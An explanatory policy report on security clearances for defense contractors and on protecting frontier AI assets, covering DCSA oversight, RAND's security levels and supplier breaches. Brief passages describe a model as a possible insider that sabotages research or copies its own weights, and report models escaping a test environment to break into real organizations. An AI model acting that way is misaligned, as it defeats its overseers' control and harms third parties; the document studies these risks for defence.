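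Most of these cases concern false statements and missing controls rather than proven theft. Aero Turbine comes closest to an actual loss, though no hacker was involved. The company and its owner allegedly gave sensitive files to an Egyptian software company whose staff weren't authorized to see them, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

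Because the payments depend on the size of the contract, not the value of the data, a machine shop with a $50,000 order and a very sensitive drawing risks only a small penalty. The law also rewards honesty more than security. A company that truthfully reports a score of 49 is much harder to sue for fraud than one with the same security that falsely reports 110, but it is just as easy to break into. Reporting the true score protects a sensitive drawing only if the customer reads the score and sends the work elsewhere.

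## How contractors cleared for classified work are overseen

Under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), the government must approve a company, its senior managers and each employee who will see classified information before they receive any. About 12,500 facilities have this approval, and government inspectors review more than a third of them each year. This screening is far more thorough than under the CUI rules, where a subcontractor can receive a marked drawing before anyone outside the company has checked its security. But NISP is slow and short of inspectors, and people it had approved carried out two of the largest known thefts of classified files.

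### The program and its rules

In January 1993, *Executive Order 12829* (National Archives, 1993) created the National Industrial Security Program, which covers classified information that the government releases to contractors, licensees and grantees. Before then, several agencies ran separate programs. The detailed requirements are in part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020), and apply to universities as well as companies.

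DCSA runs the program for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies, which account for an estimated 90 to 95 percent of classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Roughly 8,000 of the cleared facilities keep nothing classified on the premises. Their employees work with classified information at a government site or another contractor's facility.

### Getting a facility clearance

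Suppose the prime contractor in the stealth aircraft example wants the molding company to measure how much radar energy its finished panels reflect. The measurements are Secret, so the molding company needs a facility clearance. Getting one takes about six steps, some of which can overlap.

1. A sponsor asks DCSA to clear the company. The sponsor can be a government office or a contractor that already has a clearance, and the work must require access to classified information. A company can't apply on its own to improve its chances of winning business.
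2. The prime attaches a form called DD 254 to the subcontract. It specifies the level of classification, whether the company will store material or only see it elsewhere, and which guidance applies. The molding company therefore learns in writing which facts about the panel are secret, which a supplier with only CUI may never find out.
3. The company signs a security agreement with the Pentagon and names the people responsible. They include its senior manager, a facility security officer who runs security from day to day, and an official in charge of preventing insider threats. All of them need clearances, although in a small company one person can fill several of these roles. Other directors can go without if the board formally bars them from classified information.
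4. The company discloses its foreign owners, lenders, directors and business agreements on a form called SF 328.
5. Investigators check the employees who will do the work. Each one needs a favorable decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that the job requires the information. A cleared employee on another project still may not see the measurements.
6. DCSA approves the computers and the place where the company will keep the material. Classified work needs its own system, so the molding company can't use its office network.

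The slowest step is usually the background checks. The *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), from ISOO, the office that oversees the program's policy, include processing times for contractors' employees. The fastest 90 percent of first-time Top Secret clearances took an average of about 240 days in early fiscal year 2025 and 293 days in a later quarter. Secret clearances took roughly 140 to 170 days. DCSA took another 64 days on average to approve a classified computer system.

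If the molding company bought its equipment while the investigators worked, it might start testing panels after about seven months. The government can grant temporary clearances, which would shorten the wait. A company that needs a specially protected room for intelligence material may wait much longer. Industry representatives told the committee that accrediting these rooms was taking 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at a single organization.

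### Foreign owners

Many cleared companies have foreign investors, and some belong entirely to foreign companies. DCSA considers a company to be under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. That power can come from shares, a contract or a say in who sits on the board. The company can't get a clearance until it has dealt with the risk to DCSA's satisfaction.

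| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake with no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board formally denies the investor access to classified information |
| Right to a board seat, but no effective control | Security control agreement | Government-approved outside directors join the board, and a committee of cleared directors and managers oversees security |
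| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice in the business but has no access, and the company may face limits on the most sensitive material |
| Effective control, with access to the most sensitive material needed | Proxy agreement | The owner hands almost all its control to cleared US citizens |

A proxy agreement leaves the parent company owning a business it can barely direct. The parent keeps more influence under a special security agreement, but the contractor may need a separate government finding that its access to the most sensitive categories of classified information serves the national interest. Since October 2020, contractors with owners from a few closely allied countries haven't needed that finding.

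Companies complain about the disclosure form. At the March 2026 meeting, their representative said that one question, about agreements with foreign persons, was so broad that answering it took months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial deals. Companies also have only 30 days to report a significant change. Universities have a different problem, which is that DCSA evaluates them as if they were structured like businesses.

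### Passing classified work to a subcontractor

If the molding company wants a specialist laboratory to repeat the measurements, it must confirm that the laboratory has a suitable clearance and write a DD 254 for that subcontract. If the laboratory has no clearance, the molding company can sponsor it for one and wait. The laboratory must do the same before it subcontracts any of the work.

A cleared subcontractor has signed a security agreement directly with the government, unlike a lower-tier company that handles only CUI. DCSA knows where the subcontractor is, can inspect it and can withdraw its clearance without going through the prime contractor. This removes the main legal weakness of flow-down.

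The government's information still has gaps. GAO reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force have trouble seeing whether companies on their own classified contracts comply. DCSA's inspectors can't tell from its database whether a facility about to receive classified hardware has permission to store it. At the March meeting, a participant complained that some military services put their DD 254s into the central system and others didn't.

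### Supervision after the clearance

A cleared company has to train its staff, inspect itself and run a program to detect insiders who might leak information. It must report suspicious contacts, security violations, changes of ownership, and anything that casts doubt on a cleared employee's reliability. The government also runs automated checks on employees' records between investigations, which can cause delays. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that an industry representative said unresolved alerts from these checks had kept employees from moving to new jobs or programs.

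DCSA is supposed to review a facility every 12 months if it holds classified material or has foreign owners under a security arrangement, and every 18 months otherwise. One inspector can review a small office in a day if nothing classified is kept on site, but a large facility needs a team that includes computer specialists. The inspectors give a rating of superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. A company rated unsatisfactory gets a second check within 30 days, and one rated marginal gets a second check within 120 days.

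If a company can't protect its classified material, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which stops the company from receiving new classified contracts or material while it fixes the problem. If the company can't or won't fix it, DCSA can revoke the clearance. DCSA can do either without a lawsuit, and losing the clearance would probably hurt a company that depends on classified work more than most of the fraud settlements over CUI.

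The companies' own checks are often poor. In 2025, GAO held 12 discussion groups with DCSA's regional staff. Participants in half of the groups said that when a company's self-inspection was weak, an inspector would usually find problems, and some described companies that ticked every box without looking. Participants in half the groups also said that many insider-threat programs existed mainly on paper. One recalled a five-person company that described its program as "Well, we look at each other and that's it."

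That answer has some merit, since five people who share an office may notice a colleague's odd behavior sooner than software would. But it doesn't protect against a colleague who behaves normally while copying files.

### How many facilities go uninspected

DCSA's predecessor was unable to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in 2018, according to a GAO audit reported by HSToday. The figures have improved little since then.

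| Fiscal year | Industrial security staff | Staff in the field | Spending | Reviews completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 400 | 319 | $109.4 million | 49 |
| 2022 | 412 | 310 | $103.7 million | 2,775 |
| 2023 | 394 | 294 | $102.8 million | 3,618 |
| 2024 | 403 | 293 | $139.0 million | 4,692 |
| 2025 | 479 | 329 | $163.2 million | 4,634 |

The pandemic explains the low numbers in 2021 and 2022. In 2023, however, DCSA completed only 38 percent of the 9,611 reviews that were due. If about as many were due in 2025, it completed 48 percent of them. About 63 percent of all cleared facilities had no review that year, roughly the same share as in the 2018 audit. Staff grew by a fifth between 2021 and 2025, but field staff grew by only 3 percent.

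Vulnerabilities accumulate during these delays. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many for every year a review is late. The agency gives priority to facilities with important technologies or foreign owners, so the ones it skips should be less risky on average, but it can't be sure of that until it visits them.

In 2023, DCSA asked for more staff. Its preferred plan would have added 436 people, more than doubling its field staff, but by September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of DCSA's options. Pentagon officials were considering longer intervals between reviews and giving more of the work to the military services. Longer intervals would let DCSA meet more of its targets without visiting more companies.

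DCSA has also moved about 5,000 facilities that hold no classified material to a central office, which supervises them remotely. In June 2025, that office had 58 staff, most of them contractors. Participants in all 12 discussion groups criticized the office. One participant said that every facility his team received from it was "a mess," and another estimated that inspectors found 90 percent of problems by visiting. Both work in the field offices that compete with the central office for staff, which may influence their views, but remote reviewers can't see some problems, such as a safe left open.

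Companies are taking over some of the checking themselves. Since January 2026, they have been able to approve their own rooms where classified material can be stored outside safes, provided they follow DCSA's procedures. DCSA is also testing a plan to have contractors' employees do more of the work of security reviews. This approach is closer to the self-assessment that worked badly for CUI, although cleared companies still expect to be inspected at some point.

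The reviews and reports uncover problems. DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in 2025, and 1,032 unresolved vulnerabilities at the end of that fiscal year. Nearly 60 percent of the violations were data spills, meaning classified information ended up on an unclassified system, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. The contractors reported most of the violations themselves. The 815 violations amount to about one for every 15 facilities, compared with one mandatory breach report a year for every 320 companies that needed a CUI certificate. These rates aren't equivalent, since a misdirected email is a much smaller event than a break-in, but cleared companies do seem more used to reporting their mistakes.

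It is harder to tell how much classified information contractors lose. An older GAO audit, also titled *Industrial Security*, examined 93 violations and found that in 39 of them DCSA's predecessor had never determined whether the information had been compromised. GAO's 2026 audit reports the number of violations and how long they took to close, but not the number of confirmed losses.

### Snowden and Martin

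Two employees of cleared contractors caused some of the largest known losses of classified information. Edward Snowden worked for Dell and then for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of the agency's classified documents. Harold Martin worked for a series of contractors, most recently Booz Allen, and took classified material home for about two decades. FBI agents found it in his house and car in August 2016. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019.

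Both men had clearances. A background check can find debts, lies or foreign contacts, but it can't reliably predict what somebody will do years later. Both took government files from government workplaces, so even a perfect review of their employer's offices would probably have missed the thefts. The NSA controlled the computers and exits, so it was better placed than Booz Allen to notice unusual copying.

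In 2016, three years after Snowden's disclosures, the Pentagon began requiring all cleared contractors to have insider-threat programs. DCSA staff described weak programs in 2025, which suggests that many companies still treat the requirement as paperwork.

The Snowden and Martin cases show that clearances have to be combined with limits on what each person can copy, because their clearances gave both men the chance to take so much. The cases don't show that clearances are useless, since nobody knows how many spies the clearance checks turned away or deterred.

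### Compared with the rules for CUI

| | Classified information | CUI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before access | The government approves the company and each person | The company usually reports its own compliance |
| Employees | Government background checks, then automated monitoring | The company screens its own staff |
| Foreign owners | Review and binding remedies | No comparable review for most companies |
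| Government inspections | About 37% of facilities in 2025 | Perhaps 0.4% of companies a year |
| Time before work can start | Often seven months or more | None, if the company already complies |
| Penalty for weak security | Loss of clearance | Loss of contracts, or a fraud suit over false statements |

The biggest difference between contractors cleared for classified work and companies that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) is that cleared contractors must be approved before they get access. A cleared facility is also roughly 95 times as likely to get a government review in a given year, even though the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) misses most of its deadlines.

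The inspections are cheap. Even if all of DCSA's industrial security spending in 2025 had gone to them, each would have cost about $35,000, near the bottom of the $30,000 to $50,000 that PreVeil quotes for a private CMMC assessment. The true cost is lower, since the money also pays for advice, investigations of violations and a new database. Most of the clearance system's expense comes from background checks, separate computers, secure rooms and employees who wait months to start the job they were hired for.

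The Pentagon is extending its reviews of foreign ownership to unclassified work. A 2019 law requires these reviews for contracts worth more than $5 million, even if the contractor needs no clearance, with a general exception for commercial products and services. More than half of the staff DCSA added in 2025 went to its headquarters, partly to work on these reviews.

### AI models on classified networks

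The military already runs commercial AI models on classified networks. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document for putting OpenAI's models on classified networks. In May 2026, the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies for classified work, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) names seven of them: SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google.

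Anthropic's models reached classified systems through Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes." The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company is challenging in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September. Users of Maven, a Palantir system for military intelligence and targeting, were by then trying models from OpenAI and xAI.

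None of these announcements identifies which developers have facility clearances of their own. SpaceX and the large cloud companies have done classified work for years, so they almost certainly have them. The best evidence about OpenAI comes from its job advertisements. One was for a security manager with expert knowledge of part 117 and an active Top Secret clearance. An earlier one, copied by the investment firm Glynn Capital, was for a head of industrial security who would work directly with DCSA on employees' clearances and oversee the construction of secure facilities. A company normally needs a facility clearance before it can get its employees cleared, so OpenAI probably has one or has been seeking one.

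As the Palantir arrangement shows, a model can run on a classified network without its developer being cleared, because a cleared company can install and operate it. The network protects the military's questions, data and results, but the original model weights stay on the developer's commercial systems, outside that protection. A thief who copied the weights from those systems would get much the same model, though without any military adjustments or data.

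### What it would take to clear a frontier developer

To protect the weights in the same way, the government would have to treat the model as classified and clear the people and places that produce it, which would be much harder than clearing the molding company.

Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. An AI model that a developer trains with its own money and data generally doesn't meet this test. The government could bring the model within the rules by paying for it, but it could not classify an existing commercial model simply by declaring it secret.

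Clearance requirements would also exclude most foreign researchers, and leading AI developers employ many of them. Only US citizens can get a clearance, apart from rare authorizations that give a foreign expert limited access. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people training a developer's main model aren't citizens. Nearly all 300 would have to leave the project. The other 700 would wait about eight months for Top Secret clearances, adding almost a quarter to DCSA's backlog of 3,000 such cases. About 98 percent of applicants get a favorable decision, so perhaps 14 of the 700 would be rejected. Losing the foreign researchers would do far more damage than those rejections, and some of the researchers might go to work for a rival abroad.

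Foreign investors would be easier to deal with. A state-backed fund with a small stake would probably require only a board resolution if it had no board seat, or a security control agreement if it had one. Business contracts could be more trouble, because a developer that sells access to its model around the world has agreements with a huge number of foreign customers, and the form that took ordinary defense companies months to complete asks about such agreements. Developers also raise money and form partnerships often, so they would repeatedly face the 30-day deadline for reporting changes.

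If an AI developer took on classified work, its publishing would slow down or stop. A contractor needs government approval before it publishes anything about a classified contract, including the unclassified parts. A weapons laboratory can keep its classified project separate from its open research, but an AI developer would struggle to do so because the same training method may improve both the government's model and the one it sells. Researchers who moved between the teams building those models would bring ideas with them, and a reviewer would have to decide whether a new paper revealed any of those ideas.

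Shared data centers may be the hardest part. AI developers rent computing from cloud companies, in buildings that serve other customers and employ technicians without clearances. A classified training run would need isolated machines, cleared technicians and probably its own building. A spill of classified data would also be expensive. The agency that owns the data decides whether a contractor can clean a contaminated drive or must destroy it. In March 2026, the government and industry were still working on common procedures for solid-state drives. In a shared storage system, one misplaced file could force a cloud company to destroy drives that also hold other customers' data.

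A pilot program that Congress authorized for 2025 lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's approved shared systems instead of building their own. DCSA has announced a version that stores no data at the user's site. Jeff Spinnanger, a Pentagon security official, said such services would resolve up to 70 percent of the issues behind the recommendations in MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026). Shared systems could give a university team access to a protected model, but a frontier training run needs far more computing than the pilot's small users do.

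### Whether clearances suit AI work

The argument for clearances is strongest when a small number of organizations hold something that a foreign government badly wants. Officials who worried about unclassified data on the F-35 were much more confident about its classified data, which sat on isolated computers. The clearance system would give an AI developer the same isolation. It would also check the developer's staff and owners, and its inspectors could cut off the developer's work. DCSA could manage the extra load. If the government cleared 30 AI organizations and reviewed each twice a year, the 60 reviews would add just over 1 percent to the agency's current total. DCSA already gives priority to facilities with important technologies.

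The main argument against applying these rules to AI developers is that they would cause delays. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that the leading AI company can change every month. A developer that waited 12 to 18 months for a secure building could fall well behind uncleared competitors, and the government would have a secure but outdated model.

Restrictions also slow the work. An official quoted by Vincent said Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That was one person's impression, and it concerned the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which lacked many features of the commercial product. Researchers on an isolated network would face similar limits, since they couldn't freely use outside software, data or AI tools.

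Withdrawing a clearance would also be a weaker threat against a frontier developer than against a machine shop. The military depended so heavily on Anthropic's models that it needed about seven months to move most of its classified work elsewhere, even with senior officials pushing for it. That dispute was over how the military could use the models, but the military would be just as dependent if inspectors found poor security, and officials might then tolerate the problem rather than lose the model. Michael has acknowledged that relying on a single model was a mistake and wants several suppliers, which would make the threat more credible.

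As a compromise, a developer could set up a cleared unit with its own building, network and staff of US citizens, and let everyone else work as before. This would suit work that starts from a finished model, such as adapting it to classified data. But the unit would still depend on the main company for the model, and a spy there could steal the weights or tamper with the training before the model reached the classified network. DCSA's inspectors, who check how companies handle classified information, would have no reason to look at the commercial side.

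## What an AI program has to protect, and from whom

An AI research program has at least five kinds of assets that outsiders might steal: its model weights, its research methods and code, its training data, its test results, and the passwords and digital keys that its AI agents use. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as editing code or sending email.) A thief can use stolen weights almost immediately, but stolen methods, like weapons drawings, help only someone who can build with them.

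### The five assets

| Asset | Where it sits | Size | What a thief gains | Can the loss be repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Data centers, sometimes researchers' computers | A terabyte or more for some large models | A working copy of the model | No |
| Methods and code | Code, documents, messages, people's memories | From one sentence to tens of thousands of lines | Help in building every later model | No, but the advantage fades |
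| Training data | Storage servers and data suppliers | Over 10 terabytes for GPT-4, by rumor | Material that was expensive to collect and clean | No |
| Test results | The developer and outside testers | Usually small | A list of the model's abilities and weaknesses | Partly, by fixing the weaknesses and writing new tests |
| Agents' credentials | Software settings and agents' working files | Often a short string of characters | Whatever the agent is allowed to do | Yes, by cancelling them, though the thief keeps anything already taken |

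A model's weights are the product of everything its developer spent on computing, data and research. RAND (2024), a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now obsolete, but a thief who copied a newer one would avoid the same kind of expense. The thief would still need to know the model's structure, which the weights may reveal, and would need computers to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or under $7 for a million words.

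The thief would also escape the developer's supervision. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, many safeguards against misuse are in the weights or in parts closely tied to them, so a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted copy.

A developer can't get stolen weights back. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked permanently by 2024. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which affects whether takedown requests work. But a takedown request wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service that runs the model on its own computers.

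The size of the weights gives them some protection if the developer limits how fast data can leave. In one of RAND's suggested arrangements, researchers run their own code on a secure server and may each take out one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy a terabyte. An intruder who controlled 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months if the copy were compressed to a tenth of the size. RAND advises developers to plan for such compression. Size gives little protection without a limit, since the intruders in the F-35 program were able to copy several terabytes.

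Methods have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a model that cost $100 million in computing to train would cost $12.5 million two years later. Whoever steals the methods gets those savings without doing the research.

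One example is a training technique that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model they trained afterward. How long the advantage lasts depends on how soon others find the same idea, which may take weeks or years.

Training data is harder for a developer to control, since much of it comes from public websites or commercial suppliers. A thief gains little from copying public web pages and more from the cleaned or specially written material. Tampering may be a bigger danger than theft, because altered data could plant a hidden weakness in the model. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the most sensitive models, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) would require developers to isolate and screen all outside data, though they concede that nobody can yet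 screen it reliably against a skilled attacker. A developer that discovered tampering late might have to train the model again.

Test results can show an attacker which requests get past a model's safeguards. They can also show a rival government what the model can do, much as the stolen electronic warfare library could have shown China what the Navy knew about Chinese radars. If the test questions leak, a developer may accidentally train on them, which would make the scores unreliable.

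An agent's credentials are small and easy to replace, but they may give access to everything else in the table. Agents also create a version of the aggregation problem from the Navy case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another team, which can happen without an outsider breaking in.

### Where the comparison with weapons data holds

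Foreign governments want both kinds of material, and in both cases a thief can choose whichever organization guards its copy worst.

The comparison is weakest on how soon a thief can use what was stolen. Whoever stole the F-35 test plan still needed engineers, factories and years of work to build an aircraft from it. The United States could use those years to change its own design or prepare a defense. A government that stole weights and already had suitable computers could run the model within days.

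Training methods fit the comparison with engineering drawings better. A stolen method is of little use to a thief without chips, data and skilled engineers, just as a drawing is of little use without a factory. But the thief could still sell the method to someone who has those resources.

Employees in both fields can take know-how with them when they leave. But an aircraft engineer probably can't remember thousands of dimensions and tolerances, and a rival would also need the right materials and machines. An AI researcher may be able to explain an important idea in a few minutes, and a new employer with enough computers could test it that week.

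Weights are easier to protect than drawings in one way. A machinist has to see the hole positions to drill them, but most people who use a model need only its answers, so the developer can let them send it questions without letting them read or copy the weights. However, RAND points out that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally need full access to the weights. A research program that pays outside groups to study a model's inner workings would have to give up some of this protection or provide a secure place to do the work.

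Detecting a theft quickly also matters more for AI. A stolen file about an aircraft can be useful for years because the aircraft stays in service for decades, while a model may be the best in the world for only a few months. Intruders in the known defense breaches often went unnoticed for at least that long. If a developer took as long to discover a theft, the thief would already have had the model for most of its useful life.

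An AI program may also need protection from the model itself, a threat with no counterpart in weapons work. Thiergart and colleagues treat the model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy its own weights to an outside computer. Their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to this threat, although they expect many of the defenses against foreign spies to help.

### RAND's five security levels

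RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each is the protection a developer would need against one class of attacker, and RAND defined the classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login |
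| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside experts who test the defenses |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or a single insider | No direct reading of the weights, no access for outside services |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
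| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for weights not in public use |

Each level includes the measures for the levels below it. RAND drew up the levels after interviewing 32 experts and listing 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, armed break-ins and attacks through suppliers.

The rules for suppliers get stricter at each level. At SL1, a developer checks the reputation of important software before using it. At SL2, its security team reviews every new supplier. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the developer itself. The Pentagon's rule is more lenient, since a subcontractor needs only Level 2 even if the prime contractor needs Level 3 for the same information.

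SL3 also limits how many people can access the weights. RAND suggests letting no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights through the restricted server, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of the experts wanted far fewer people, in the low tens, but others thought that was unnecessary or impractical.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND presents them as rough benchmarks, not a standard. It said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

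### What has happened to the scale since 2024

In the March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues try to turn SL5 into requirements that a developer could follow. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They started from NIST SP 800-53, the catalog that also supplied the first version of clause 7012, and included a flow-down requirement that extends to suppliers' suppliers.

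Under the draft, the most sensitive models stay on a network with no outside connections. Their weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each confined to one building. Any data beyond what an enclave's connection allows out must be carried out on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, and they ask for ideas. For a program spread over many organizations, this may be the most restrictive rule in the draft.

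The equipment isn't ready either. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on another processor for some protections that SL5 would require in the AI chip itself. Chipmakers also don't design commercial chips to withstand physical attack. A developer has to request such features years before the chips exist, so the draft concentrates on work that takes a long time. The lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report has since called for a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from IFP, a Washington think tank.

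Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to methods in July 2026, after consulting 20 experts. Their central recommendation is to divide research into compartments, so that few people know all of it. At the second level, teams do this informally by sharing sensitive work only with those who need it. At the third, the developer formally classifies its research and has people sign a separate agreement for each compartment. The fifth includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and housing on site. Many researchers would probably refuse to live that way. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the stricter measures outweigh the drawbacks.

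Developers say little about which security level they meet. In *Security*, a talk that the AI safety organization FAR.AI published, the speaker gave a personal estimate because nobody had stated the level publicly. The speaker added that some model weights were still on researchers' laptops. A developer that allows this doesn't meet SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

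Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but that doesn't commit either company to it. In August 2026, Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. That is a sign of effort, but it doesn't show how secure the weights are. Even if developers announced a security level, the Pentagon's experience with self-reported scores is a reason to have someone else check it.

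### How the Pentagon's requirements compare

RAND includes NIST SP 800-171, the standard with 110 requirements for CUI, among its measures for SL3. It also includes the measures of CMMC Level 3, which the Pentagon was still defining in 2024 and which now adds 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172.

RAND and NIST seem to disagree about what the extra requirements can do. NIST wrote SP 800-172 to defend against advanced persistent threats, many of which work for governments. RAND expected CMMC Level 3 to be useful against persistent attackers who do not work for a state. Against state hackers, it called for stronger protection, with the High level of FedRAMP (the government's cloud security program) at SL4 and protection equal to that of the most sensitive Top Secret material at SL5.

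Neither organization says which of RAND's levels a company would reach by meeting the NIST requirements and nothing else. The following estimate is an inference from the two lists:

- With all 110 points, a company would be close to SL2 but might not fully meet it. RAND wants hardware security keys for anyone who handles weights, and security updates within seven days on personal devices and 21 days on main systems. Revision 2 of the NIST standard requires neither the keys nor the deadlines.
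- With the 24 additional requirements, it would be somewhere between SL2 and SL3. It would have round-the-clock monitoring and yearly penetration tests, but NIST wrote its lists for government information in general. They don't cover the special interfaces that let people use a model without copying it.

If this estimate is roughly right, a company with a perfect CMMC score would be able to protect its weights from ordinary criminals but not from the foreign intelligence services that stole the weapons data. Other experts might place the standards half a level higher or lower. Even if the standards belonged a full level higher, a company with a perfect score would fall short of SL4, the first level meant to stop state hackers.

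### AI companies reached through suppliers

In October 2026, a security startup named Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency had founded the startup a few months earlier. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT, not by attacking Anthropic's model.

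The two companies agree on the route but not on how serious the intrusion was.

| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Pay and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, internal messages about advanced models | A limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, with some customer contact and account details |
| What they didn't reach | | Weights, source code, customers' conversations |
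| Conduct of the test | Kept access to data to the minimum | Cathedral broke the program's rules and did not disclose all its testing |
| Detection | | Monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day |

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) is the source for Anthropic's complaint about the rules and its statement about customer details. Anthropic runs a program that lets outsiders look for flaws, and Chowdhary reports that Cathedral did its test under that program. Both companies have a stake in how serious the finding appears, since Cathedral is a new security startup that benefits from a dramatic result and Anthropic benefits from a small one.

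If Anthropic's account is accurate, its protection of the weights held. Its methods may still have been exposed, because researchers discuss them in messages and meetings, and Cathedral says its agents reached messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Neither company has published what was in those messages, which may have contained valuable research or only office gossip.

Anthropic also noticed the intrusion much sooner than most of the defense contractors noticed theirs. But its monitoring caught only some of the activity, and Cathedral eventually reported itself. A spy would not have done that, so the case doesn't show how long a real intruder could have stayed.

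Neither company has named the software suppliers or the flaws. That helps keep other attackers from copying the method, but other customers of the same suppliers can't tell from the news reports whether they are exposed.

Outside testers create a different risk, because they need access to models that the public can't use. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had reached the internet from a supplier's test environment and broken into the systems of three real organizations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identified the supplier as Irregular and reported that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" over internet access. Nobody stole anything from Anthropic, but the incidents show that security expertise doesn't always prevent a supplier from setting up a test wrongly, since Irregular specializes in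 AI security and its technology chief had contributed to the SL5 draft.

Data-labeling companies, whose workers write or grade training examples, can also expose a developer, even without access to the weights, because the instructions they receive may reveal what the developer wants its next model to learn. RAND lists suppliers with access to information as a route for attackers, separate from suppliers of software and equipment.

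### What AI changes for a small company

American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic's AI model Mythos has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May of a coming "patch wave", a surge of updates to fix flaws found with AI's help. Attackers exploit only some flaws, including at least 186 of those discovered in 2022, according to a crowdsourced database cited by RAND. If that share stays the same while the total number of flaws doubles, the number they exploit will double too.

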